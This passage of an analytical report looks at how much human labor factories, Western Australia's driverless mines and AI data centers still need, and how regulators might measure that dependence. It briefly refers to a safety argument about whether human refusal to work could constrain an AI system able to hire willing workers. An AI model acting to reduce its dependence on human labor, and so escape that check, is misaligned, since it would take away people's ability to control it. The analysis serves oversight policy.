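SmartFactoryKL, a research association in Kaiserslautern that develops new production methods, deliberately aims below the highest level of autonomy. Its *Production Level 4* equates Level 5 in manufacturing with factories that operate without people, and rejects that as the direction of development. In its vision, machines make many decisions, but people remain the "final authority", and a person on site can follow, question and overrule each decision.

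Part of the reason is that robots quickly reach their limits when a factory has to set up its workstations for a new product, and people can make such changes faster and with fewer errors. SmartFactoryKL also predicts that robots will never have some human abilities, such as creativity and a concept of space and time. That prediction is so sweeping that it weakens the case for keeping people in the factory.

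For a law about human dependence, the two roles in this vision are different. The factory needs the people who set up the workstations, because it could not switch to a new product without them. People who only check the software's decisions have authority over the factory, but production could continue after they went home. A rule that every factory must have a human final authority would give people control while they were there, but it would not make the factory depend on them.

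Krä and colleagues found that the driving levels did not fit the driverless vehicles that carry parts between workstations in factories, because carrying parts may involve no person at all. They instead graded four tasks: navigation, collision avoidance, charging and deciding which vehicle does which job. The grade for each task depends on how much of it the vehicles handle themselves rather than leave to an outside system, which may be a person or a computer. Charging here means only keeping track of the battery's charge, so a vehicle could get the highest grade for it even if a mechanic replaced its worn-out batteries.

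### What a law that copied "Level 5" would cover

The top levels look alike from a distance, since each involves a system that works without people in some sense. They differ in the work that remains:

| Scale | What the top level requires | What people still do there |
|---|---|---|
| WIB/NAMUR, Level 5 | All process units run between planned shutdowns, with no unexpected stops from breakdowns | Maintenance during shutdowns, and business-level supply chain work, which the scale leaves out |
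| TM Forum, Level 5 | Systems handle all five activities in all scenarios, including setting goals | In principle nothing in operations, and robots make the site visits |
| Plattform Industrie 4.0, Level 5 | Autonomous operation in all areas | Nothing that requires them to be present during operation |
| SmartFactoryKL, Level 4 by choice | Machines run production and make many decisions | Final decisions, complex work and setting up for new products |

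If a legislature banned "Level 5 facilities" and a court used the relevant industry's scale to interpret the term, a refinery at WIB/NAMUR's Level 5 would be illegal even if it could not keep operating without the hundreds of workers who came in for each planned shutdown. If the ban was meant to keep facilities dependent on people, it would prohibit a plant that still depended on them.

The WIB and NAMUR matrix covers the translation of business needs into plant functions such as scheduling, but not supply chain management at the business level. A Level 5 refinery might therefore also rely on people elsewhere to buy its raw materials and sell its products, a kind of hidden labor that a later section examines. A legislature worried about a general refusal to work might still want the ban despite this dependence on people, because a refinery with enough crude oil and several years until its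 next shutdown could keep running through a long strike by its maintenance crews.

The same ban would probably be too narrow for telecom networks. A network that repaired its own masts with robots would need very little human labor, but it would be at Level 4, and therefore legal, as long as its owners still helped to set its goals. The ban would apply only once the network chose its own goals, which is close to the strict meaning of autonomy in the ISO/IEC definition for AI systems.

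WIB/NAMUR's Level 5 requires every process unit to be autonomous, and TM Forum's requires autonomy in every scenario. A company could therefore avoid a ban that started at Level 5 by leaving one minor unit or scenario to people, even if everything important ran without them. A ban that started at Level 4 would close this gap but would cover far more, possibly including NBN Co's automated corrections for the weather.

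Parts of these definitions would be more useful in a statute than their level numbers. Lawmakers could turn WIB/NAMUR's idea of running between planned shutdowns into a legal test by adding a maximum number of months and specifying which supplies the plant could have in stock. TM Forum's division into tasks could help them list the work reserved for people, but they would need to add the physical jobs.

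### Who does the scoring

Companies usually score themselves on these scales. Litjens and colleagues want the matrix to help users find their current level and see what they need to reach the next one. They keep its wording general because companies work differently, and they expect to revise the matrix in response to users' comments. STL Partners' *What I learned at Innovate Asia about the progress of network autonomy* notes that telecom operators also mostly scored themselves until June 2025.

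Self-assessment suits a company that wants to improve. Its engineers know the plant better than any visitor, and they gain nothing by deceiving themselves about which job to automate next. General wording also does little harm, because two plants can interpret a row of the grading table differently and both get useful advice. An enforcement agency, however, would need both plants to get the same answer.

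TM Forum has moved some way toward outside checks. Under the validation service it launched in June 2025, only evaluators who have completed its training can submit an assessment for validation. TM Forum reported that 13 member companies had taken the training, including IBM, which advises operators on reaching higher levels. In China, CAICT, a government research institute, will supply some of the experts, according to Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation*.

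These evaluators check claims by operators who want a high score. TM Forum promotes the service as a way for early adopters to advertise their lead. Under a legal limit, operators would want a low score, which the questionnaire makes fairly easy to get. For example, an operator whose system filters alarms entirely by itself could have an engineer hand-write filtering rules that the system doesn't need. The operator could then truthfully choose the answer for partial automation, and an evaluator trained to look for exaggeration would have no obvious reason to object.

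## Which human jobs remain at Western Australia's driverless mines, and how are the mines regulated?

The Pilbara, in the north of Western Australia, has some of the world's largest iron ore mines. Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue, the biggest companies there, now move much of their ore in driverless trucks. Rio Tinto began introducing autonomous machines in the late 2000s, so there is a long record of the work people still do at mines without drivers. The state's safety rules for driverless machines do not use levels of autonomy.

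Rio Tinto had more than 360 self-driving trucks, about 84% of its Pilbara fleet, when the BBC visited its Greater Nammuldi mine, apparently in 2024 (*Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*). By August 2026 the share had passed 90%, according to the trade magazine Mine, and BHP's South Flank mine had a fully automated fleet of 41 trucks. HVIA's *WA leads way on autonomous vehicles* reports that Fortescue oversees more than 200 driverless trucks from a center in Perth, the state capital.

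### How a driverless haul truck works

A haul truck carries rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump and returns empty. This job is easier to automate than drilling, blasting or repairs because the truck repeats the same routes on a site the company controls.

The company first maps the mine's roads and marks out a zone for the driverless trucks. Dispatch software then assigns each truck places to load and dump. The truck follows a set course using satellite positioning, while lasers and radars at the front and rear scan for obstacles. If a large rock falls off one truck, the next truck detects it and stops, and a person presumably then has to clear the road.

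People can enter the zone only under set rules. At Greater Nammuldi, every vehicle entering the zone carries a high-accuracy GPS unit. The driver logs on at the gate, and a controller confirms by radio that the vehicle has appeared in the system. The software surrounds the vehicle with a virtual bubble, and the driverless trucks slow down or stop if they get too close. A screen in the cab shows the route each nearby truck is about to take. Every vehicle also has a red emergency button that can stop the system.

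On SAE's scale for cars, such a truck would roughly match Level 4, since it can stop safely by itself but works only in a limited area. Much of its success depends on how carefully people manage that area. At Greater Nammuldi, for example, Rio Tinto keeps its few manually driven haul trucks in a separate part of the mine, so the driverless ones rarely have to predict what a human truck driver will do.

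### Which jobs moved to Perth

Rio Tinto's operations center is in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers south of Greater Nammuldi. Its staff oversee the trucks at all 17 of the company's Pilbara mines, nearly 40 autonomous drills and the railway that takes the ore to port. They also control some of the processing and port equipment.

The center has about one controller for every 25 driverless trucks, so 360 trucks need about 15 controllers at a time, compared with 360 drivers if people drove them. Covering every shift with four crews would take about 60 controllers. HVIA, an association of heavy vehicle companies, says hundreds of Rio Tinto staff work through the center, so most of them probably do something other than supervise trucks.

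Drilling jobs have moved to Perth largely unchanged. A former manual driller who now directs autonomous drills from there told the BBC that it is the same job without the dust and noise. Truck driving has mostly disappeared. Rio Tinto says that nobody has lost a job because of automation, and that its drivers became controllers, learned to operate other machines or went to drive manual trucks elsewhere. Even so, the number of driving jobs has clearly fallen. Shane Roulstone of the Western Mine Workers Alliance, which represents workers in the region, expects the company to eventually run out of other places to put people.

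The trains are mostly driverless too. A train can't leave its track, so the software mainly has to manage speed, braking and signals. Rio Tinto made its first driverless ore delivery by rail in July 2018.

### Who still works at the mine

About 400 people are at Greater Nammuldi at any one time, and the site has just over 50 driverless trucks. That is nearly eight people per truck, though many of those people do work unrelated to the trucks and some will be off shift.

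The state's code of practice for these machines, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), gives a good idea of what the others do, because it lists the reasons people have to enter the trucks' zone. Together with the BBC's account, it suggests roughly this division of work:

| Work | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
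| Hauling | Drive, load after load | Supervise from Perth, about 25 trucks each |
| Drilling | Drill holes for explosives | Direct the drills from Perth |
| Loading and bulldozing | Very little without an operator | Operate excavators, loaders and dozers |
| Road upkeep | Spray water to keep dust down, at a few sites | Drive the other water carts and repair the roads |
| Fuel and supplies | Drive to the fuel bay | Keep the zone stocked with fuel and water |
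| Breakdowns | Detect many faults and stop | Inspect, repair, recalibrate and recover the trucks |
| Mapping | Follow the mine's digital map | Survey the pit and update the map as it changes |

Driverless trucks still depend on people operating excavators to load them. Komatsu and Caterpillar, which make most of the world's driverless haul trucks, are developing excavators, loaders and dozers that work without staff. If they succeed, these machines could replace the people who load the trucks, as driverless trucks replaced the drivers.

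Road upkeep may also be hard to do without. During the BBC's visit, rough ground alone stopped a couple of trucks, where a human driver would probably have slowed down and carried on. Automation can therefore increase the need for some kinds of labor, at least until the trucks improve.

The map needs similar care because each blast changes the shape of the mine. The department's list of risks includes outdated survey plans and road junctions that exist in the software but not on the ground. It also includes staff turnover, because a mine can lose the few people who understand its system.

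Ordinary vehicles also remain in use. WorkSafe WA, the state's safety regulator, calls light vehicles essential to mining in its *Incident Summary March 2026 edition* (2026) and warns about how often they roll over on long unsealed roads.

Some of the remaining jobs exist only because other people are there. Nobody lives permanently at Greater Nammuldi, so the company flies its workers in and has to feed and house them. When a flight home was canceled during the BBC's visit, 150 people needed dinner and a bed. The mine couldn't run for long without cooks, but only because other workers, such as the mechanics, need to eat. If those workers' jobs were automated, the mine wouldn't need cooks, so a headcount overstates how many separate jobs would have to be automated before the site could run without people.

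### What triggers a legal duty

Mines in Western Australia must follow the Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022, which apply the state's *Work Health and Safety Act 2020* to mining. The regulations class driverless trucks as "externally-controlled plant", a category that covers any machine whose operator is neither on it nor touching it, whether autonomous, semi-autonomous or remote-controlled. A bulldozer that someone steers with a joystick from a nearby hut is in the same category as a driverless truck that shares its controller with 24 others.

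An inspector can usually apply this definition by looking into the cab. The same check can't establish a car's SAE level, since an empty car can be Level 3 or Level 4. The mining rules avoid this problem because they don't distinguish between the two cases. A mine's obligations depend mainly on its hazards and on changes to its operations.

The mine operator must write a management plan for any hazard that could reasonably be expected to kill several people, in one accident or a series of them. Roads where heavy machines operate can be such a hazard, whether or not the machines have drivers. If they are, the operator must consider, among other things, how externally controlled machines will interact with pedestrians and other vehicles.

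A separate rule requires the operator to make sure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that these machines do not endanger people at the mine. If the control room is away from the mine, the business that runs it has a similar duty. This closes a gap in the 2015 code, which does not apply to remote operations centers.

The regulations class introducing externally-controlled vehicles or production drills, or substantially changing them, as a "high risk mining activity". The operator must send the regulator details of the design, the safety features, the limits on where the machines can work and the risks, then wait 45 days before going ahead. The regulator can shorten the wait or reject an incomplete notice. If it does nothing, the law treats the notice as acknowledged after 45 days.

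This is a much lighter requirement than a license. Under the older mining safety law, a company needed approval for a project management plan. The 2015 code treated adding driverless machines to an existing mine as a substantial change that called for an addition to the plan. The state replaced that law's health and safety provisions on 31 March 2022, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *What safety legislation applies to mining operations?*.

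The 45-day rule depends on the kind of machine, not on how much human work it replaces. Under this rule, a robot that drove around the pit repairing trucks would require a notice, but one bolted to the workshop floor would not, even if it replaced more mechanics. The operator would still have to review the mine's safety system if the operation changed, but that review is about the risk of injury and doesn't cover job losses.

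### The code of practice and the railway

The code dates from 2015 and was the world's first of its kind. The state wrote it because the law at the time did not specifically cover autonomous systems, as PACE Today's *WA launches world first autonomous safety codes* explains. A company may use another method if it is at least as safe, but a court can use the code as evidence of what was reasonably practicable.

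The code defines an autonomous machine as one intended to do its job within fixed limits without anyone intervening or steering it. A semi-autonomous machine does only part of its job this way. Like SAE's definition, this one depends on intent, but that causes less trouble here because the code treats both kinds of machine the same, so very little depends on how a machine is classified.

WorkSafe WA still publishes the code, and its page *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, last updated in February 2025, still cites the 1994 act. In 2026 the state added a broader WorkSafe WA code, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, which covers traffic plans, haul road design and upkeep, and vehicle choice.

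Neither of these codes governs the ore trains. The 2015 code excludes machines that run on rails, and railways have their own safety regulator, the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator, which approved Rio Tinto's driverless trains in May 2018. A law on self-sufficient industry that relied only on the mining rules could therefore miss the railway, even though a Pilbara mine without one would soon run out of space to store its ore.

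### Accidents and their causes

In 2014, a driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine hit a water cart driven by a person. The driver did not know the truck was about to turn into his path, and the truck was going too fast to avoid him. He had minor injuries, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY*.

The screens at Greater Nammuldi now give drivers the information the Jimblebar driver lacked, but only if they look. An approaching truck alarmed the BBC's reporter, who realized afterward that the screen had been showing the truck's turn.

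Robin Burgess-Limerick, a professor at the University of Queensland, has analyzed incidents with autonomous equipment that mines reported to regulators. In some, trucks lost traction on wet roads because they were poor at detecting moisture. In other incidents, field staff lost track of what was happening around them, which better screens might have prevented. Burgess-Limerick warns that controllers can have too much to do at once, and that people can trust the trucks so much that they take risks near them.

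In May 2024, a driverless train on the railway ran into the back of a broken-down train while workers were repairing its front end. The workers got clear before the collision. The accident shows that driverless transport can still depend on people working in dangerous places, because a broken-down train can't move until a crew reaches it.

The driverless mines aren't necessarily more dangerous than the others. In AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*, BHP says that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without autonomous trucks. The mines may differ in other ways, but Burgess-Limerick also considers automation a large improvement in safety.

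### Could these rules limit self-sufficiency?

A Pilbara mine can have almost no truck drivers and still need hundreds of people. Western Australia regulates these mines in detail without deciding how autonomous each one is. A law meant to keep sites dependent on people could borrow some of the state's methods, such as advance notice, but it would need to require different information.

Under the 2015 code, for example, a company has to report a truck that fails to stop when told to, but not one that fails to start. This makes sense for safety, because a truck that won't move is unlikely to hit anyone. But the stuck truck is more informative for a law about dependence, because it shows that the mine needed a person to get going again.

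The regulations also require certain people to be present. Most mines need a site senior executive, who must be the most senior executive at or near the mine, pass a law exam and have at least two years' experience of working at a mine. If the post is vacant for seven days, mining has to stop until the company fills it. This requirement is much harder to meet with a token employee than a rule that only requires somebody on site. But the trucks could physically keep running without the executive, so the requirement protects people only while whoever controls the mine obeys the law.

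Some of the other posts would no longer be required if a mine had no workers. A mine needs a noise officer only if someone there is likely to be exposed to too much noise, and an electrical supervisor only if an electrician works there. A partnership that employs nobody at its mine does not need a site senior executive, but the partners must perform the executive's functions themselves. This exception was probably meant for small groups working their own claims, but it has no size limit.

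Another definition in the regulations is based on the assumption that a mine without miners is idle. A mine is on "care and maintenance" if nobody may enter except to look after, guard or maintain the site or its equipment. This normally describes a mine that has stopped producing but, read literally, it would also cover a fully automated mine at full production whose only visitors were mechanics and guards.

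The most useful rule for measuring dependence on human labor may be the one that requires each mine to report, every quarter, the average number of people who worked there and the total hours they worked. A legislature could use these figures to track how much labor a mine needs as it automates, particularly if it also collected the tonnage. It would have to add the hours worked in Perth, or a mine would seem to need fewer people each time a driller moved to the operations center. It would also have to record what the hours were for, because an hour in the camp kitchen currently counts the same as an hour spent getting a broken truck moving.

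## What human labor does an AI data center still need?

An AI data center has far fewer moving parts than a mine. It consists mostly of racks of servers, which often hold eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. These chips train and run AI systems. Pumps and chillers carry the heat away, and transformers, batteries and generators keep the power steady. The servers compute without human help, so nearly all the remaining labor goes into repairing and maintaining equipment, guarding the site and expanding it.

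### Chips, cables and drives

Something fails every day at a large site. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that stopped unexpectedly 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs to a server, the whole job stopped about nine times a day. Hardware caused 78% of the stops. GPU memory was the most common cause, at 23%, while switches and cables accounted for 5% and drives for 4%.

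The rate used to be higher. Lablup, a company that makes software for GPU clusters, reports in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) that when Meta trained Llama 3, a job on up to 16,384 GPUs stopped 419 times in 54 days. That is nearly four stops a day per 1,000 servers.

When a server fails, software now finds it, removes it from the job and restarts the work on a spare. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test Meta's diagnostic tool, which identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Engineers still have to investigate chips that produce wrong answers without reporting a fault. Meta traced 37 stops caused by such chips to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days.

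Many failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites figures showing that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of them at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The rest need a reset, which software can often do, or a repair, which usually means that a technician pulls out the server and reseats or replaces a part. The technician doesn't have to hurry, because a spare has already taken over. The site's own staff can't do some repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month and that many of those failures needed the vendor.

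Network links inside the building fail too, though estimates of how often differ widely. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, repeats a calculation that assumes each link lasts five years on average. A job on 100,000 GPUs would then hit its first failure within half an hour and have about 55 a day. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Alibaba measured a monthly failure rate of 0.057% for such links, which would mean about two failures a day. A technician has to replace the failed cable or transceiver (the plug-in device that turns electrical signals into light), though software can route traffic around the dead link in the meantime if there is a second path. If a digger cuts the fiber outside the site, the fiber company has to send a crew to find the break and splice it.

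### Cooling, power and security

Water takes little labor at the newest sites because they recirculate the same liquid. Oracle (2025) expects each building on its campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, to need about 12,625 gallons of water a year, or a few tanker loads. The chillers and pumps take more labor. Controllers adjust temperatures and flows automatically, but engineers with mechanical training inspect and repair the equipment.

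Operators publish much less about how often chillers break than how often GPUs do. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 stops in Meta's job, but people were maintaining it throughout, so the figure doesn't show how long the cooling would last without them.

How much work the power supply needs depends on where the electricity comes from. Abilene draws mainly on the Texas grid and will use its gas turbines for backup. Oracle's site in Shackelford County, Texas, is to run on its own gas engines, and its site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, on its own turbines, independently of the local grid. Operators commonly test a backup generator by running it about once a month. An engine that runs around the clock typically needs new oil and spark plugs several times a year, and eventually an overhaul by specialists.

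Batteries and generators take over automatically in a blackout, but "critical facilities engineers" maintain them and the chillers, according to Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*. Duke Capital Partners' *Manager, Operations*, an advertisement from the AI company xAI, describes a manager who would deal with outside maintenance contractors, fiber providers, makers of generating equipment and fuel suppliers. The next section follows their supply chains.

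Guards also work around the clock. Staffing one post at all hours takes more than four full-time people, so ten posts take more than forty. Cameras and badge readers do some of the monitoring. Like the cooks in the Pilbara, though, the guards do not keep the machines running.

### Construction and refits

Builders do far more work than operators in a site's first years. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a figure of about five person-years of skilled labor for each megawatt of new data center, plus six for each megawatt of new generation. At those rates, a 1,000-megawatt site with its own new power plant would take about 11,000 person-years from electricians, pipefitters and other trades.

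Some builders will return after a data center hall is finished. Fortune's *Inside today’s AI data centers* (2026) reports that companies plan the largest campuses in phases over decades, and that older data centers need refits before they can run modern AI. Robots have taken over a few repetitive outdoor jobs. *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) describes machines that help build solar power for Meta's Hyperion data center. If all the builders left, a finished hall would keep running, but the site couldn't grow or take equipment that needed new wiring and pipes.

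### How many people per megawatt?

Published figures for permanent jobs at the Abilene data center range from 57 to nearly 1,700. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the lowest is a contractual minimum and that one of the developers expected more than 100 jobs. TBPN Digest's *Inside Stargate* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg report, gives a projection of 357. Oracle's figure of nearly 1,700 on-site jobs includes those at a nearby expansion.

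The table converts such counts into ratios using Epoch AI's July 2026 estimate of 824 megawatts at Abilene. For Oracle's figure, it uses the 1,200 megawatts that the trade publication DCD reported were planned for the campus, plus 600 for the expansion. The Kansas City figures come from Built In, and the Virginia figures come from Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026).

| Site | Permanent jobs | Megawatts | Jobs per megawatt | Builders |
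|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, lower projection | 357 | 824 | 0.4 | Over 6,400 a day in September 2025 |
| Abilene and expansion, Oracle's projection | Nearly 1,700 | About 1,800 | 0.9 | As above |
| Google, Kansas City, projected | 200 | 500 | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| All data centers in Virginia, 2024 | About 7,600 | 5,050 | 1.5 | Not counted |

The ratios are only roughly comparable, because Epoch AI counts just the power available to the computers. Oracle also has reason to count high, since it wants towns to welcome its sites, and Food & Water Watch has reason to count low, since it is campaigning for a moratorium on data centers. Pitcock, an Oracle executive, writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (2026) that a site typically employs more than a thousand people once it is running. Lightcast, a labor data company, reviewed economic reports and found a range of 50 to 400, though Oracle's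 campuses are unusually large and some will have power plants.

The figures for xAI in Memphis are weaker still. Oligarch Watch, a critical newsletter, found only 99 apparent employees online in January (*Imported talent, local pollution*, 2026), though the local chamber of commerce had promised 500. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts xAI's newer site there at 946 megawatts in August. That would be 0.1 jobs per megawatt with 99 employees and 0.5 with 500, but many technicians have no public profile, and some staff may work at xAI's older site.

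Contractors make up a large part of the permanent workforce, and a count of employees misses them. A typical 250,000-square-foot data center building in Virginia has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors, according to a state study quoted by the recruitment firm Classet. Most published totals for the large AI sites don't separate contractors from employees.

Some of the work can also move elsewhere. Revelio Labs, another labor data company, points out that engineers at the biggest cloud companies can work from headquarters. Technicians still have to work on site, and Oracle required applicants for technician jobs at Abilene to live within 50 miles.

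### How fast would the servers run down?

Meta's failure rate can be used to estimate roughly how much computing capacity would remain if nobody replaced anything. Suppose power, cooling and the network keep working, software takes each broken server out of service, and servers fail at random at a steady rate. If a fraction *r* of the servers fails each day, the share still working after *t* days is e^(−*rt*).

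In a pessimistic version of the example, every hardware-related stop permanently disables a server, so the daily loss is 2.3 × 0.78, or about 1.8 servers per 1,000. In an optimistic version, restarting fixes 73% of all stops, as in the 256-GPU study, and the other 27% each permanently disable a server. The daily loss is about 0.6 servers per 1,000.

| Servers still working | After one week | After one month | After one year |
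|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh version | 98.8% | 94.8% | 52% |
| Mild version | 99.6% | 98.2% | 80% |

A cluster of 4,000 servers would lose about 50 in the first week of the harsh version and about 1,900 in a year. IBM's monthly failure rates of 2–5% give almost the same range of survival after a year, from 54% to 78%. *GATE* (2025), a paper on the economics of AI, reports that GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted 2.8 years on average. At that rate, about 70% would survive a year.

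Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster has a failure every 18 minutes. With eight GPUs per server, that is nearly three times as many failures per server as in the smaller job. At that rate, only 16% of the servers would remain after a year in the harsh version and 53% in the mild one.

On the other hand, the harsh version probably counts some servers several times, because a few bad ones cause many of the problems. In the 63-server cluster that Lablup studied, three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Removing those three should lower the average failure rate. Low failure rates also depend partly on earlier human work. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after engineers dealt with recurring faults.

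Spare servers would delay the decline. Lablup's cluster kept 3 of its 63 servers in reserve. A site with the same share of spares could replace every server it lost for about four weeks in the harsh version, or eleven weeks in the mild one.

The assumption about cooling and power matters more than any of this. If Abilene's eight buildings are the same size and one permanently lost its cooling, the campus would lose an eighth of its capacity almost at once. Individual server failures would take more than ten weeks to remove as much capacity, even in the harsh version. A fault in a shared power system could stop several buildings together.

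A site can also lose useful work faster than it loses servers. A training job normally needs all of its GPUs at once, so one failure halts the whole job until a spare takes over. Meta estimated that at 100,000 GPUs, these halts would leave only 44% of the time for training. It then developed a method that lets unaffected groups of GPUs keep training, which raised the figure to 80%. A site that answers users' requests would lose less work because it can split that work into smaller jobs.

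### Robots that swap parts

Self-driving tuggers already move heavy server racks in Meta's data centers, and a wheeled robot tracks inventory at several sites, according to the technology site tbreak. Meta is also testing the inventory robot for inspections, but its camera can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people still do some of the checks.

Automation of repairs is at an earlier stage. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes trials of robots from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB that swap cables, switch servers off and on, and reseat parts. The robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Microsoft researchers have built a two-arm system in which one arm moves cables out of the way and the other plugs a transceiver into the cleared port. The system worked both in simulation and on real arms.

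Robots that only swap cables would not replace many technicians, since cables and switches together caused only 5% of the stops in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Robots would have to replace GPUs or whole servers to take over most of the repair work, and these are heavy and expensive to drop. Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's data centers, told DCD that the company was interested in robotics mainly because some new servers would be very heavy, and that it still needed people.

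### The data center on the seabed

Microsoft has also tested the opposite approach, which is to repair nothing. In 2018 its Project Natick lowered a sealed steel cylinder of servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for 25 months. Six of the 855 servers failed, DCD reports, compared with eight of 135 in a matching group on land. (The BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* put the underwater failures at eight, which is still under 1%.)

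Microsoft's team thought the servers failed less often mainly because the cylinder was filled with nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and because nobody was inside to knock things loose. If the second reason is right, technicians cause some of the failures they repair, and a site might run down more slowly without them than its past repair records suggest. Microsoft planned to leave servers that failed early switched off in such centers and have crews replace the whole set about every five years.

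AI servers are much harder to run without repairs than Natick's were. Even Natick's land group lost only about 3% of its servers a year, compared with 20% to 48% for the AI servers in the example above. The cylinder also drew its power from Orkney's grid, and lowering or lifting it required a full day, a barge and calm seas.

Walsh says the project worked, but Microsoft has ended it. China has continued with the idea on a small scale. The first phase of an underwater data center in Shanghai has a capacity of 2.3 megawatts and a control center on shore, according to Zhang (2026) in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that repairing an underwater center may mean lifting an entire module to the surface.

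### Near-independence or strong dependence?

If the projection of 357 jobs is right, Abilene will have one permanent worker for about every 2,900 H100-equivalent GPUs. Each worker would look after a lot of equipment, but the site would still depend on them. If all 357 left, more and more servers would fail over the following months, and a failed pump or transformer could shut down a building at any time. Nobody has shown that a large AI site can run for a year without repairs, and the robots now being tested could not do most of those repairs.

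The workers can be replaced. Oracle supports a 12-week technician course for veterans and military families, so a determined owner could train new technicians within a few months. People who can overhaul a gas turbine or rebuild a large chiller are scarcer, but a site needs them less often, and they mostly work for other companies.

A data center therefore depends heavily on certain work but only weakly on the particular people who do it. Its need for human work would make a general refusal more effective if the refusal lasted for months and specialist contractors joined in. That need would do little to constrain an owner or AI system that could find a few hundred willing workers, which is the weakness Cotra identified in the safety argument. Requiring a minimum number of staff per megawatt wouldn't fix this.

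### What a regulator could count

The number of people on site is the simplest figure to collect, but the range for Abilene shows that it means little without a fixed definition. Quarterly reports of hours worked, like those from Western Australia's mines, would be a better model if they covered contractors and broke down the hours by task.

Contractor visits need a separate record. A turbine specialist who comes for one week a year adds almost nothing to the total hours, yet the site may be unable to run for long without that visit. Gate logs already show who came and when, so the regulator would mainly need to add which equipment each contractor worked on. It would also have to record repairs that a vendor's staff made remotely.

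The number of parts replaced may be the hardest of the three to fake, because GPUs, drives and pumps have serial numbers and invoices. It is most useful alongside the technicians' hours. If a site still replaces 300 parts a month but those hours have fallen by half, probably either robots have taken over some of the work or the equipment has become easier to service. If both numbers have fallen, the equipment might have become more reliable, or the owner might have stopped repairing it, as Microsoft did with its servers on the seabed. To tell which, the regulator would also need to know what share of the servers still work.

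## When can a robot fleet and its supply chain sustain themselves?

A data center whose robots replaced every failed part would still rely on people if staffed factories made the parts. Whether machines could keep going without humans therefore depends on the whole supply chain, and counting the workers at one site measures only the last step.

### Skilled robots, simple machines

Suppose a company owns 1,000 humanoid robots that can do any job a person can do. Each lasts 2,000 working hours, and making a replacement takes 2,500 hours of robot work, including all the mining, smelting and parts-making. The fleet can work two million hours before it wears out, enough to build 800 robots. Those 800 can build only 640. The fleet eventually shrinks to nothing, even though it needs no human direction and does nothing except replace itself. If the same robots lasted 20,000 hours, replacing them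 would take an eighth of their working time, and the fleet could grow.

These numbers are made up, but durability is one of the main reasons Lee doubts that robots will soon replace people. He argues that a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not pay for itself, whereas a human body can work for decades.

The reverse case, a capable system made of machines with almost no autonomy, is common on production lines. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, considers humanoids too costly, clumsy and slow for most manufacturing. In *Toward deep automation*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, he describes a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A line of 1,000 simple devices, each making one of the motions, can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten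 times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much per dollar.

Somebody still has to build and repair such a line. Drexler ranks automating this one-off work among the hardest parts of automation but also among the least important, because the jobs are rare. That ranking makes sense if the aim is cheap goods, but for self-sufficiency the rare jobs matter most, since one broken device can stop the other 999.

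### FANUC's robot factories

FANUC, a Japanese company, uses its own robots to build more robots. In 2021 it made about 8,000 a month and had capacity for 11,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) describes a FANUC manufacturing system that runs unattended for 720 hours (30 days), and attributes this to its materials handling as well as its robots.

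FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* gives a more modest account. It mentions unmanned operation "for long hours, including nights and weekends" only at the factories that machine parts. At other plants, people work with robots to assemble heavy components.

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes robots that pick raw pieces out of a jumbled pile and load them into machine tools. If a camera fails to find a piece, the robot tries again instead of stopping the line. Driverless carriers link the stages, and a conveyor takes the finished parts to the robot factory next door. Inspecting parts by eye and checking screws remain difficult to automate. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes a newer plant for motor parts, where machines also top up the cutting fluid and change the jaws that grip the metal. But the company also improved the ventilation there to make the air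 safe for people, so it evidently expects some to be inside.

FANUC also buys parts from other companies. It says on its supplier page, *Goals/Performance*, that it needs to make many more robots over the next few years and expects trouble getting enough parts. It asks suppliers to get its approval before they change their workers, machines, methods or materials. A 30-day run therefore shows that the machines can work through a month's supplies unaided, but not that they could obtain the next month's.

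### Closure

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports a NASA study from the summer of 1980 that proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would dig up lunar soil and build copies of itself. Its designers asked whether the factory had "closure", meaning that it could provide everything needed to build another factory like itself.

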